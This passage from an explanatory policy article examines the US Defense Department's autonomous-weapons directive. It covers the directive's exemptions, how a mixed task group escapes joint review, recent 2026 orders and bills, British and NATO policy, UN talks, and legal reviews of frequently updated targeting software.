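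The last three exemptions apply only to weapons that target "materiel", which broadly means equipment, not people. The directive uses the definition in a separate Pentagon dictionary and has no explanation of how the term applies to an aircraft with a pilot inside.

The exemption for bases and crewed platforms includes "networked defense", so an autonomous launcher can stand miles from the base it protects and still qualify, as long as an operator supervises it. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader in one respect, because it doesn't require the attack to be fast or large. A weapon that defends an uncrewed boat can therefore qualify when one that defends a crewed ship might not.

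Exempt weapons still need ordinary purchasing approval, legal review and testing, and officials should document why the exemption applies. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover.

There is a good case for exempting these defences, because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile and armed forces have used automatic guns and interceptors for decades. But Phalanx on a crewed ship and Patriot at an air base both fit the exemption, so they would probably not have gone through senior review even if the directive had existed before the accidents of 1991 and 2003. The exemption also depends on a weapon's intended target, and the Patriot crews of 2003 thought they were firing at missiles.

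### The task group in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review. It first excludes weapons that an earlier approval covers and those meant only for semi-autonomous use. It then applies the other three exemptions in turn, and any weapon left needs review. The results below for the cruiser, boat and fighter assume that no earlier approval covers any of their weapons.

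| Weapon | Why it does or doesn't qualify for an exemption | Senior reviews needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruiser's missile | An officer selects every target | No |
| Cruiser's gun, on automatic | An operator supervises it, and it defends a crewed ship | No |
| Boat's interceptors, if they hold fire when the link fails | An operator supervises them, and they defend the boat or the cruiser | No |
| Boat's interceptors, if they keep selecting targets when the link fails | Nobody can stop them after the failure | Yes |
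| Fighter's missile | The pilot selects every target | No |

The cruiser's missile would probably stay exempt even if it had an automatic mode, as long as the crew supervised it and used that mode only to defend ships against fast or large attacks.

The boat is the hardest case. Under the Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, the operator must be able to intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The boat's builder might argue that the interceptors are always operator-supervised because the design includes a veto, but a veto that disappears when an enemy jams the link doesn't meet that definition. Whether the boat needs senior review therefore depends on the instruction that people load before it sails.

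If the boat holds fire, exemptions allow the whole group to go to sea. Each exemption may be reasonable by itself, but none requires anyone to consider the returning fighter's route past both the gun and the boat.

### What examines the group as a whole

Nothing in the flowchart covers the combination. Several general duties in the directive could, if the people responsible interpret them broadly.

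| Duty | Who has it | What it could reveal in the task group |
|---|---|---|
| Test in realistic conditions and look for emergent behaviour | The services, with DOT&E overseeing some programmes | How the gun reacts to a damaged friendly fighter |
| Watch for changes in design or environment that need more tests | The service that owns the weapon, with Pentagon testing officials | What happens when the boat joins the cruiser's network |
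| Include the weapons in mission planning | Combatant commanders | Whether the fighter's route home crosses the gun's field of fire |
| Write joint doctrine and training | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Who tells the pilot that the gun is on automatic |

CSIS argues that officials still apply the directive mainly to the drone or missile that delivers the force, even though the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs these weapons. Just Security raises a similar concern about weapons that become parts of a "larger mesh" of connected platforms. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, which supports this concern. An unarmed radar aircraft and the software that combines its tracks with a ship's might both fall outside the directive, although an error in either could cause an attack.

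Defenders of the directive's current text can reply that its definition depends on what a system does, not on its shape, so officials can already treat software that selects and engages targets as part of a weapon system. The duty to test in realistic conditions also gives testers good reason to include the networks and friendly aircraft that a weapon will encounter. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology.

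This reply works better for testing than for approval. A conscientious tester could put the cruiser, boat and fighter in one trial, but the directive doesn't clearly require it, and no official has to approve the three as a group. If the Navy owns the ships and the Air Force owns the fighter, each service can meet its duties by testing only its own equipment.

CSIS would extend the definition to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would close the gap but might also cover far too many programs, including those that plan routes or allocate fuel for a strike. Three senior officials could not review them all carefully. A narrower rule might require a joint test whenever an upgrade lets one system choose another's targets or change its control mode. That would cover new shore software that directs an old missile, without requiring senior review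 of every planning tool.

### An overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

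The order calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI systems whose operation people can monitor and correct. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This provision could matter a great deal for upgrades, because it would stop a supplier from quietly changing one part of a mixed force. It would not by itself show how an approved change affects the other parts.

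The existing directive permits autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service points out that its requirement for human judgment does not mean a human must be in the loop. Officials don't always describe this policy accurately. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Updating the directive to require a human in the loop would prohibit the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot.

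Congress may also act. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
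- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The repository could be especially useful for mixed forces. In 2003, a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the F/A-18 shootdown, but nobody warned the units in Kuwait. The requirement for supervision could be stricter than current policy, depending on how officials apply it to drones that have lost their links. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

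### Pressure for speed and a new command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered faster approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. In a September memo, he told reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). In a corrected copy dated 5 November, he told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

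Delay is risky, since a drone may kill people at an undefended base when a new weapon could have stopped it. But many of these weapons already qualify for the base-defence exemption, so ordinary safety and legal reviews may be the main checks they face. If officials must justify every refusal but not every approval, they have a reason to approve a weapon whose effect on nearby aircraft is uncertain. The September memo partly addresses this by making the task force a repository for technical data and common hazard assessments, so one unit could learn of a problem another has found.

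Oversight of drones is also changing. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems in the summer. He then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It would have "service-like authorities", though the Pentagon wants legislation to establish them, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

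A single command could set common rules for what drones do when they lose a link, so fighter pilots would not have to learn a different rule for each service's drones. It could also split control in a new way if it controlled an uncrewed boat while the Navy controlled the cruiser beside it. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Those components may be the best place to test drones together with older ships and aircraft, but only if they have authority over both.

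### British and NATO policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon in real time or set limits beforehand. Like the American policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", it allows a weapon to choose a target within limits that a person has approved, though the British wording sounds stricter. The British policy also puts more emphasis on human involvement throughout a system's life, which gives officials a reason to reassess the system after an upgrade.

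NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, sets broader principles. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. The Pentagon has nearly the same principle. NATO's version applies to military uses of AI in general, so it covers targeting software whether or not it counts as a weapon. But the strategy has no equivalent of the American flowchart, and each ally still approves its own weapons. A British ship and an American drone can therefore share tracks over Link 16 after passing different national reviews, neither of which had to examine the two together.

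### The decision in Geneva

Governments at a UN arms conference agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The agreement falls well short of a UN plan, described by Just Security, that had called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

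The expert group's 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of one or more weapons and other technological components. This could cover a launcher, a distant radar and the software that connects them, which would suit a mixed force better than a definition limited to the missile. It is unclear how many connected parts would count as one system under this definition, or how the future rules will treat an old weapon that gains autonomy through an upgrade. Negotiators could address upgrades by applying the rules to any change that lets a weapon select targets, whatever the weapon's age.

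### Legal reviews of software that keeps changing

Many states already have a binding duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in a 2006 guide that modified weapons need review too, including existing weapons whose function changes.

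Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its forces have conducted legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Weapons exempt from the separate senior review still need a legal review. The directive requires a legal review both when a service buys an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon and when it modifies one.

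The phrase "means or method of warfare" could be broad enough for lawyers to review a network or a way of combining weapons. But a lawful combination can still endanger friendly forces. The law of war protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, and generally doesn't prohibit an accidental attack on one's own jet. Legal reviewers might therefore have found no reason to forbid the use of Gettysburg's equipment, even if they had discovered the IFF fault. Evidence of the fault would still have been relevant to the risk to airliners.

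Any review is harder when the software keeps changing. Wood and Hamilton point out that armed forces have good reasons to retrain a model on recent data from a war, but testing the new version may take longer than producing the next one. Suppose a supplier finishes a new version every four weeks and a full review takes 12. By the time officials approve version 1, the supplier is finishing version 4. The force can then use either an approved version that is 12 weeks old or a current one that nobody has reviewed.

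Small changes in training data can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. A new version might recognise more enemy drones but mistake a friendly drone for an enemy because the friendly drone looks different from below. If reviewers find this fault only at the end, engineers may have to redo every later version they built on that model.

Wood and Hamilton want military legal and operational advisers to work inside defence companies, where the companies could consult them at any time. Review would then run alongside development instead of starting at the end, and should catch problems when they are cheaper to fix. But companies could ignore the advice, and advisers might find it harder to reject a weapon they had helped design. The final decision should therefore stay with someone outside the project.

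The proposal also works best when one company controls the software. An adviser at the boat's manufacturer may never see the update that another supplier is preparing for the cruiser. Officials could instead approve a range of permitted changes and a fixed set of joint tests. A new version that stayed within the range and passed the tests could enter service quickly, while any other version would need a full review. For the example task group, one test should send a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF transponder back towards the cruiser while the gun and the boat are both on automatic.
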